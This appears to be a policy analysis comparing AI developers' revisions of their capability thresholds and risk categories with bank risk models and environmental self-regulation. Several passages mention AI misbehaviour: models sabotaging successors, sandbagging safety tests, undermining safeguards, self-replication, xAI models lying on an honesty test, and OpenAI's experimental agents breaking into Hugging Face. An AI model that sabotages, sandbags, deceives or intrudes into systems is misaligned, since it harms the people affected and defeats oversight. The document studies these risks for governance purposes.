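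A bank can also understate its risk through the method it chooses, before it calculates anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova compared banks' choices of simulation method, holding period and length of historical data, and found that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. Of the banking evidence, this is the closest parallel to setting a capability threshold, because a developer also sets the threshold before it tests the model.

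Regulators responded by leaving banks less discretion. Basel III, the successor agreement, sets minimum values for banks' estimates and limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below the standard one. In 2017 the European Central Bank started a review of banks' models that involved about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. In a later review of the evidence, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favoured simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to a bank's total lending and other assets. They noted that national regulators also care about their own banks' competitiveness, which makes common rules harder to agree on. The common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose for AI thresholds would serve the same purpose as the Basel III minimums, and could meet resistance for the same reason.

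### Plants that planned their own pollution cuts

State laws on toxic chemicals are the main evidence that firms can write their own plans without making them worthless. Fourteen US states required industrial plants to review their production processes and develop their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used differences between states to estimate the laws' effect, and found that plants subject to them cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did.

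*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* reports similar findings. It uses differences in the timing and content of states' pollution-prevention programmes, and finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect releases. It also finds a significant effect from the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990.

Plants report their own releases, however, so a drop in the reported figures could reflect less pollution or only less reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* cautions that closer monitoring by regulators could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well regulators can verify them. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that requirements of this type can bring improvements, but that these are unlikely to be large or reliable enough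 for society to depend on such requirements as its main form of environmental protection.

Plants made modest improvements even though they could have written undemanding plans, much as banks reported low risks. One likely reason is that planning can save money, since a plant that wastes less solvent has to buy less of it. Another is that an ambitious plan was not necessarily risky for the plant. Massachusetts, for example, required plants to write plans but not to carry them out, so a manager there could miss a demanding goal without penalty.

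SB 53 combines elements of the rules in both industries. Like the state pollution laws, it requires developers to think through risks and write down a plan, which could improve safety in the same way, by making managers look at hazards they had neglected. It also requires developers to comply with their plans, which discourages ambitious plans much as the capital rules discourage banks from being candid about risk. The Massachusetts design avoids this problem, but only by giving up the power to enforce the plan.

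### Climate claims and privacy policies

Companies sometimes respond to liability by withdrawing a promise altogether. In June 2024 Canada amended its Competition Act to require that businesses be able to substantiate their environmental claims, with large penalties for those that couldn't. Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers that had advertised a plan to reach net-zero emissions, promptly removed the content from its website and blamed the uncertainty the amendments had created.

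The removal doesn't show whether the claims were false. A company will take down a claim it can't support, but it may also take down a true one if defending it in court would cost more than the claim is worth. Either way, the public loses a statement it could have used to judge the company. A large AI developer must keep some framework public, but it could still withdraw promises that go beyond what SB 53 requires.

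Privacy law is a closer match. Since 2004 California has required commercial websites that collect residents' personal information to post a privacy policy and comply with it, while letting companies choose most of their own practices. SB 53 has nearly the same design. The Federal Trade Commission also treats a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the agency's charges that it had violated an earlier order over its privacy practices.

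A company whose privacy policy reserves the right to share users' data breaks no promise by sharing it. Enforcing privacy policies therefore punishes companies more readily for misleading users than for collecting too much data. Since 2020, California's consumer privacy law has given residents rights over their data that do not depend on what a company promises.

The Canadian and privacy examples illustrate the incentive but don't measure it. Unlike the German bank study, they include no comparison with similar companies that made the same promises without facing liability. Pathways Alliance acted when the law changed, so the law is a likely cause, but one group's website doesn't show how common the response was.

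### How far the comparison applies to AI

A bank gains from every small reduction in its risk estimates, across thousands of loans and for as long as it holds them, but an AI developer gains only if its choice of threshold, or its judgement of a model, determines whether safeguards are required. If developers understate risk as banks do, the bias should appear in a few decisions about models near a threshold, and an average across all of a company's assessments would hide it.

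Like banks, developers may also gain from delay alone. Begley and colleagues point out that a bank can report a low risk today and accept a higher capital requirement later, when it may be able to raise capital more cheaply. A developer whose model is ready now but whose safeguards need another six months has a similar reason to delay concluding that the model has reached a threshold.

Regulators have far more data for catching a bank that underestimates its losses. Suppose a bank loses more than it estimated on 2% of trading days instead of the expected 1%. If the days are independent, it has about a 56% chance of exceeding its estimate at least five times in a year of 250 trading days, which is enough to bring extra scrutiny. An accurate bank has about an 11% chance. Even with 250 observations, regulators would miss the inaccurate bank in nearly half of all years.

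An AI developer may release only a few major models a year, and it has no daily results against which to check its judgement that a model could not help a novice make a biological weapon. An attack using the model could prove the judgement wrong, but the threshold exists to prevent such an attack. If no attack happens, the developer may have judged the model correctly, or nobody may have tried to misuse it.

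German supervisors also had powers that California lacks. They approved each model before a bank could use it to set capital requirements. Banks had to show that they had already used the model internally for three years, and then had to validate it every year. Behn and colleagues suggest that supervisors could still miss the problem because they had hundreds of models to check, assessed them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates that would have revealed it. Without advance approval or annual validation, an AI developer could probably bias its judgement in its own favour more easily than the banks did.

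In another respect, developers have less room than banks to make changes unnoticed. A large bank may have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which only its staff and supervisors see. A safety framework contains a few published thresholds, and anyone can compare a new version with the old one. German banks seem to have avoided the changes that supervisors would most easily notice. If developers are similarly careful, they will be more willing to interpret a vague threshold in their own favor, or to rely on tests that are unlikely to reveal the capability, than to raise a published threshold. Comparing framework versions would reveal a raised threshold but could miss the other two practices.

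In the bank studies, banks with the least capital shaded their estimates most, which suggests watching the AI developers that would be hurt most by delaying a release, perhaps because they have fallen behind rivals or need to raise money. But there are too few large developers for a reliable statistical test. SB 53 also took effect for all of them on the same day, so there is no comparison group like the German loans that had not yet moved to the new method. The banking evidence makes shading by AI developers more plausible, but the German figure of 22% to 29% can't be used to estimate how much to expect.

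Outside information limited the shading in both countries. Banks shaded less for publicly traded borrowers in the United States and, in Germany, for the few companies with an external credit rating, which a supervisor could compare with the bank's own estimate. An independent evaluator with full access to a model could provide a similar check on an AI developer, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to use one.

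## Raising or redefining the capability level

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all changed their capability thresholds since early 2025. A revision makes a threshold harder to reach if a model could meet the old wording but not the new one. Some revisions make a threshold harder to reach for one kind of model and easier for another, so they don't clearly raise or lower it overall. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the clearest example of one that became harder to reach.

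### Anthropic drops its lower threshold for AI research

A model that speeds up AI research could bring on other dangerous capabilities faster than developers can prepare for them. In March 2025 Anthropic set two thresholds for this risk. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Once a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had mitigated them.

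By early 2026 Anthropic's models were getting close to the AI R&D-4 threshold. On 10 February the company said on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling out the capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). It also found the necessary assessments more subjective than it would like.

Fourteen days later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had already been interpreting AI R&D-5 this way. The change therefore left the higher threshold roughly where it was and removed the lower one. A model that could do a junior researcher's entire job without doubling the pace of AI progress would have crossed AI R&D-4 but would not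 reach the new threshold.

Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold shortly before one of its models was likely to reach it, as the incentive view predicts. But the company avoided less work than the timing suggests, because much of what the threshold would have required was already under way. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed AI R&D-4. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day it announced that the model had not crossed the threshold.

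Version 3.0 also added a threshold for AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. To meet it, a system needs extensive access to sensitive assets but only a "moderate" capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, so this threshold is probably easier to reach than AI R&D-4 was. Once a system reaches it, Anthropic must describe its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the level of risk in regular Risk Reports. It no longer has to argue that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that making this argument is now only a recommendation to the industry as a whole.

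Anthropic had loosened a threshold in a similar way before any law required safety frameworks. Its first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", at which it would run more tests and speed up its preparations. It said it no longer believed that these capabilities, at the original level, called for the stronger safeguards.

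### Three definitions in five months

Anthropic then revised the new research threshold twice:

| Version | Effective date | When the threshold is met |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation, and the trend could lead to greater acceleration |
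| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration |

Anthropic presented the April revision as a clarification. Readers had noticed that version 3.0 could refer either to doubling researchers' productivity or to doubling the pace of AI progress, and the company confirmed that it meant the latter. That threshold is harder to reach, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for computing time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, and effective scale would grow about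 81 times.

The two readings can give very different results. In autumn 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The evaluator METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The employees' figure comes from informal polls and interviews and could be much too high. Even so, a threshold based on productivity would probably have taken effect well before one based on progress.

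The April version also changed the baseline from a fixed historical period to an estimate of what would have happened without AI's help. This could make the threshold easier or harder to reach. Suppose a measure of AI capability rose by 10 points a year between 2018 and 2024, and no extended period without AI's help was faster. The February threshold would then require 20 points a year. The April threshold would require 12 if progress without AI's help would now have slowed to 6 points a year, or 28 if higher spending would have raised it to 14.

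The July revision removed the first possibility and kept the second. In the slowing scenario, progress must now reach 20 points, not just 12, so a year with 13 points of progress would meet the April condition but not the July one. The July threshold can never be easier to reach than the April one, because Anthropic kept the April comparison and added another.

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a case in which AI progress is steady or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this case should not meet the threshold, because the trend might well continue instead of accelerating. The threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace, and the company admits that this has been difficult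 to define.

That is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose, but the revision does not cover a model that does most of a company's research without speeding up overall progress. Such a model would be in a good position to sabotage its successors. Anthropic's separate sabotage threshold covers that danger, but with lighter commitments.

### Anthropic declares the research threshold met

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report assessed the models the company had on 15 July, a week after the stricter definition took effect. Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

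METR, which had access to a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private report's figures that AI progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

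The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. METR's figure of 1.9 for the acceleration since October 2025 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic could therefore have defended either conclusion in good faith, and outsiders could not have checked it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

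On 10 November Anthropic agreed, announcing in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the April revision lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed acceleration. In that respect the revision made the threshold easier to reach.

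The declaration is evidence against a simple version of the incentive view, since Anthropic could have gone on denying that it had met the threshold. But declaring it had also become much cheaper. Version 3.4 makes protection against state-backed thieves, the costliest part of AI R&D-5, only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan at this threshold consists of:

- research projects on unusually strong security;
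- logging all critical AI development and using AI to check the logs for threats;
- systematic tests of its models' behaviour;
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its bug bounty programmes do;
- Risk Reports with external review.

Some of this was finished before the declaration. Anthropic had launched the security research by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met its goal for internal testing on 6 October, five weeks before the declaration. S in the earlier formula had fallen a long way, so the company had less reason to avoid the threshold. This supports Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged candour, but the company gained that candour by promising less.

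The choice of document may also have mattered. A company selling shares can be liable to investors if its prospectus omits an important risk, so securities law gave Anthropic a reason to disclose that it had met the threshold. SB 53 gives it much less reason to do so, because Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate document to meet its duties under the law. Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

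On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its plan for this threshold includes no such pause, so the pause is not evidence that the threshold itself is demanding.

### Chemical and biological weapons

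In version 3.0, Anthropic also replaced its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction with CB-1, which covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, which covers novel ones.

CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold. Both cover models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon. CB-1 is slightly narrower because it counts only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The difference has had little practical effect because Anthropic has kept the safeguards it adopted for the old threshold.

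CB-2, which replaced the CBRN-4 threshold, is probably easier to reach in one respect but harder in another. CBRN-4 concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, while CB-2 originally concerned significant help to any threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Such a team probably starts with less expertise than a state programme, so a less capable model could help it significantly. But CB-2 also required that the weapon be capable of damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19, which excludes many weapons a state might want.

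In May 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2 again, lowering the required damage but raising the required capability. A weapon now qualifies if it could cause consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The model must be able to substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. It would have to enable a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, to complete the whole process without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred.

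Neither the February nor the May definition of CB-2 is stricter in every case. A model that greatly speeds up such a team's work on a pathogen far worse than COVID-19, but doesn't replace the specialist, meets only the February definition. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19, meets only the May definition. The first model seems more likely to appear soon, since AI systems usually become useful assistants before they can replace the best experts. If so, the revision made CB-2 harder to reach in practice.

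Anthropic said it adopted the new definition because it better tracks the threat the company is concerned about. This is plausible, because "significantly help" is vague and could describe a model that only saves an expert team some reading. Zvi observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's definitions have generally changed from simpler statements to more specific ones. Specific definitions are easier for outsiders to check, but they also contain more conditions, and the developer can conclude that a model is below the threshold if it finds that the model fails any one of them.

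### OpenAI's removal of Low and Medium

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each risk category. In April 2025 the company removed the two lower levels. This loosened the framework less than it may appear, because a Medium rating had never required safeguards before release. OpenAI could release any model rated Medium or lower after accounting for any safeguards. For example, it released GPT-4o with a Medium rating for persuasion.

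When OpenAI removed the Low and Medium ratings, it gave the public less information without changing when safeguards became due. Previously, readers could tell that a model was approaching High when it moved from Low to Medium. Now OpenAI need only report that a model is below High, and outsiders must look for signs of progress in the individual test results.

The same revision narrowed High in biology in one respect. Under the 2023 wording, a model also reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a new biological or chemical threat. The 2025 wording covers only help to novices with known threats. Help to experts now counts under Critical, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. A model that enabled an expert to create a new but less dangerous agent would have been High in 2023 and might reach no level under the 2025 wording. The change had little practical effect, because OpenAI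 treated ChatGPT agent as High three months later anyway.

OpenAI announced in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, that it would rewrite its safety rules. Two weeks later it classified GPT-6 Astra under the existing levels, and no published rewrite is known to have changed the definitions of High or Critical since. The rewrite will be a useful test because models have now reached High in two risk categories and Critical in one. Raising those levels would relax safeguards that are already due, which is harder to explain than raising a threshold no model has reached.

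### Google DeepMind's early-warning levels

Google DeepMind appears to have tightened its framework in April 2026, when it added levels below its existing thresholds to give earlier warning of dangerous capabilities. The effect depends on what the company must do when a model reaches one of these levels. If it must install safeguards, the new level is a lower capability threshold. If it only has to test more often, monitoring improves but safeguards are still required at the same point as before.

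When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks, Google learned that the threshold was near but did not yet have to apply the safeguards. A company could add many early-warning levels to look cautious while committing to little. These levels would still be useful to outsiders, because a developer that has reported passing one can less easily claim to be surprised when its next model crosses the threshold. They also make it more obvious if the developer then raises the threshold.

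### xAI's numeric limits

Most developers define thresholds in words, but xAI set some of its limits as numbers in the framework it published in August 2025. Under the framework, xAI can release a model only if it lies less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise indicate is true. xAI also requires that its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the questions about biological and chemical weapons that they should refuse.

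These numbers limit how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, whereas a capability threshold concerns what the model can do. The same issue still arises because the developer decides how demanding the limits are. Under a limit of 1 in 2, a model can lie in nearly half of the test's cases.

By xAI's own published figures, Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, so the company had set a limit of 50% that its existing model already met. Its next major release, Grok 4.1, came out in November 2025 and was less honest but still passed, lying 49% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it didn't. On a test with 1,000 questions, for example, a result of 49% would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so it couldn't show with any confidence that the model's true rate was below 50%.

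This is some of the clearest evidence that a developer will choose a lenient limit for itself, but it doesn't show that legal enforcement was the reason. The limit was also within reach of near-term models, since Grok 4.1 came within one percentage point of it.

A numeric limit is easier to enforce. An outsider with access to the model can run a public test such as MASK and compare the result with the limit, whereas a threshold such as "significantly help" requires a judgement that the developer can dispute. In the formula, a numeric limit therefore raises e, the chance of a penalty. This increases the expected penalty for breaking the limit, which gives a developer more reason to choose a lenient number or avoid setting one.

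### Thresholds that took effect

Several thresholds have taken effect, whereas a developer that wanted only to avoid safeguards would set them all out of reach. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, active since May 2025, continue under CB-1. OpenAI classified models as High in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026. In September 2026, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

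OpenAI's Critical classification is the strongest evidence against the incentive view. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, and the company had not first made it easier to satisfy, whereas Anthropic had done so with its research threshold. The classification also had a commercial cost, because OpenAI limited access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. However, OpenAI had less discretion than usual. Its experimental agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so it would have been hard to defend a claim that its most capable model was not a serious cyber risk.

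The earlier declarations were precautionary, and safeguards already in development made caution easier. Anthropic also reduced what ASL-3 required eight days before activating it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect model weights against. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly affect the risk. The capability threshold stayed the same, so comparing thresholds alone would not reveal that reaching it now required less security.

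Some of these declarations came before SB 53 took effect and some after. OpenAI declared one threshold reached in the second half of 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026, so there is no sign that it stopped declaring them once it could be penalised. But its models also became much more capable during 2026, so the comparison can't show how many thresholds it would have declared reached without the law.

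### The EU Code's rule on further tiers

Once a model reaches a developer's highest threshold, the framework defines no greater level of danger that would require stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra has reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has reached the highest threshold its policy lists for automated research.

The EU Code of Practice addresses this problem by requiring at least one tier beyond a model's current abilities. The rule applies to each systemic risk separately, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier for one risk must add a higher tier for that risk. Anthropic had made a similar commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one, but dropped it in March 2025 because its thresholds did not fall into neat levels. The Code introduced its rule four months later.

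The rule does not specify how far away the next tier must be. Suppose a model can already help a novice reproduce a known pathogen. The developer could set the next tier at helping a biology graduate make that pathogen more transmissible, which its next model might be able to do. It could instead set the tier at designing and producing an entirely new pathogen without human help, which might be many years away. The current model has reached neither tier, so either choice satisfies this part of the Code.

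The rule could even encourage distant thresholds, because a developer that chooses a remote tier avoids having to add safeguards and define another tier as soon as it might with a near one. The Code partly counters this by requiring the tiers to be appropriate and asking signatories to estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. If a developer forecast 2035, the AI Office could see that its next tier was remote and ask why there were no tiers in between.

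## Removing risk categories

When a developer drops a risk category, it also drops every capability threshold in that category. The developer no longer has to test for that kind of harm, and no model, however capable, can trigger a requirement for safeguards against it. In the earlier illustrative example, a developer facing no law saved $80 million by raising a threshold until a model had only a 10% chance of reaching it. Dropping the category would save the full $100 million, plus whatever any higher threshold in it would have cost.

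Removing a risk category is harder when the law lists it, because a compliance framework that left it out might break the law. California's SB 53 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU Code specifies four risks for its signatories to assess: those weapons (counted as one risk), cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which is not on SB 53's list. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example for developers that draws mainly on the Code, has the same four.

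### OpenAI drops persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had four risk categories, including persuasion. A model counted as Medium risk if its output was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. It counted as High if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect an election, and as Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI described a Critical model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

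OpenAI also promised to stop developing any model still rated Critical after safeguards. It described the four categories as the minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

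In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reported that the company's recent models had already reached Medium in this category, so the next level up could have blocked a release. That doesn't show that a model was about to reach that level, because there is a wide gap between being as persuasive as an ordinary op-ed, which is Medium, and being as persuasive as someone who can swing a national election, which is the next level.

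OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two reasons for no longer tracking persuasion. First, OpenAI argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions at the level of society, and it pointed to its work on standards for labelling where media come from and its support for state bills on the subject. Second, it wrote that persuasion did not fit its five new criteria for tracked risks, but it did not say which of them persuasion failed. Each risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible without advanced AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

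Persuasion probably didn't fail the measurability criterion, since OpenAI had been rating its models on persuasion for more than a year. It seems more likely to have failed the last criterion. Voters can change their minds again and a country can hold another election, so harm from persuasion is often neither immediate nor permanent. But thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that people might be unable to undo the harm because the model had persuaded them not to. This objection is strongest at the Critical level, which OpenAI had described in 2023 in terms that would surely count as severe.

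OpenAI replaced the persuasion category with rules about use. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the company's Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. Most of these measures apply after a model is released. OpenAI can close the account of a user who breaks the rules, but no level of persuasive ability would oblige the company to hold a model back.

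In 2023, OpenAI's persuasion tests included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). The 2025 version of its safety framework still mentions both, under new areas that OpenAI promised to study but did not commit to tracking.

Critics objected to the change, partly because of its timing. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous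 to children or to people in authoritarian states.

A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, told Goldman and Kahn that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation. He thought persuasion was difficult to test before release and less clearly defined than help with weapons or cyberattacks. This is a good argument about influence operations, because they depend on many accounts working together, which a company can see in its usage records but not in a test. But if a model could talk almost anyone into anything, monitoring would reveal the problem only after the public had begun using it, so the argument is a poor one for that risk.

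The removal partly fits the incentive view, because safeguards against persuasion could lose a developer business. The skill a model uses to write propaganda also helps it write advertising copy, speeches and cover letters. A developer loses much less by making a model refuse questions about pathogens. But OpenAI acted before any law could penalise it for breaking its framework. Goldman and Kahn noted that even in Europe, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that the latest draft of the Code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

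### Categories that OpenAI demoted

The same revision created "research categories" for risks that OpenAI would study without setting capability thresholds, and moved nuclear and radiological threats into them. Under the 2023 framework, a model was rated High if it gave meaningfully improved help to someone with basic training who was trying to create such a threat. OpenAI has set no threshold for these threats since April 2025, though it says it may heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

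OpenAI explained that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so the company can't fully study the risk, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. These barriers suggest that its models were far from the threshold. If so, removing the threshold did little to reduce the company's obligations, and avoiding them was probably not the motive.

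OpenAI also demoted some risks from models escaping human control, a more consequential change. In 2023 a model was Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction, or copy its own weights past OpenAI's existing security. The 2025 version split this category. Self-improvement kept its thresholds, while self-replication and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, became research categories. OpenAI said its account of these threats was not yet developed enough to track them. Thezvi accepted the change for nuclear risks but strongly disliked this one, arguing that autonomy was advancing too quickly to leave untracked.

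OpenAI also added two research categories, one for sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on safety tests, and one for models that undermine their safeguards. A research category can still create a duty. If a model has long-range autonomy, which is also a research category, and is High or Critical in a tracked category, the framework calls for a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safeguards of this kind. OpenAI has not defined any level of long-range autonomy, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has enough of it for the duty to apply.

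### What Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy

In February 2026, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its Responsible Scaling Policy, as well as references to cyber operations. It did not explain the removals in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. At the same time, Anthropic added the sabotage threshold described earlier.

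Cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy. Anthropic had listed them only as a capability under "active assessment", with no threshold, so deleting the references did not free it from any safeguards. The deletion did remove a public sign that Anthropic might add a cyber threshold later. Its removal mattered more in February 2026 than it would have a year earlier, because OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability that month.

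Williams and Freund's explanation fits nuclear weapons better than cyberattacks. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would require developers to test for four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations, so the company evidently still thought that cyberattacks could be catastrophic.

Anthropic has also kept safeguards against cyberattacks. It made a model called Mythos Preview available for defensive security work to its Project Glasswing partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. According to its page on voluntary commitments, it restricts vulnerability research on some models, and security professionals must apply for an exemption. A company can therefore still manage a risk that its policy leaves out. But Anthropic could relax these measures at any time without breaching or revising its Responsible Scaling Policy.

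By July the policy still had no threshold for cyber, nuclear or radiological risks. The closest is the threshold for automated research, which extends in principle to weapons development and so might apply to a model that could do the work of a large weapons laboratory. A small group would need far less capability to build a radiological device, and for now Anthropic tests only for automated AI research.

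Anthropic kept the same risks in its compliance framework. The December 2025 announcement of that framework listed cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage and loss of control, with a system of tiers for assessing them. Anthropic narrowed its voluntary policy two months later. The compliance framework may have made this easier, since the company could drop risks from the policy without appearing to abandon them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) supports this reading, as it states that the company wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and to meet other legal requirements through separate documents.

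The definition of catastrophe also matters. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the word for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, whereas SB 53 applies it to harms involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A radiological attack that killed 100 people would count under the law but probably not under the policy.

Readers can still only guess at Anthropic's reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that outside observers generally struggle to distinguish reasonable adaptation from weakening unless a developer publishes its changes with justifications. SB 53 would have required the company to justify a material change of this kind to its compliance framework, but it does not require a justification for changes to a voluntary policy.

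### Manipulation returns

In contrast to OpenAI, Google DeepMind added a risk category, harmful manipulation, to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, two months after the EU published the final Code. The category covers models with strong manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to cause large-scale harm. Like weapons and cyberattacks, it is a misuse risk for which the company defines "critical capability levels", its term for capability thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) also lists harmful manipulation among Google DeepMind's misuse risks and shows no equivalent among OpenAI's tracked or research categories.

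The Code may have prompted this, but the timing is the only evidence. Google DeepMind could also have been responding to its own research on persuasion. California's law probably did not prompt it, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

Anthropic's descriptions of its compliance framework changed in a similar way. The December 2025 announcement, which was about California, did not mention manipulation, but by 23 July 2026 the list of risk categories on Anthropic's website included it. Ten days later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. Anthropic may have added the category to prepare for that date, or it may have had the category from the start and left it out of an announcement aimed at Californian readers.

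OpenAI's case is clearer because the company had publicly dropped persuasion as a risk category from its Preparedness Framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code, brings manipulation back as one of four risk categories. This category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The company is not known to have restored a persuasion category to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

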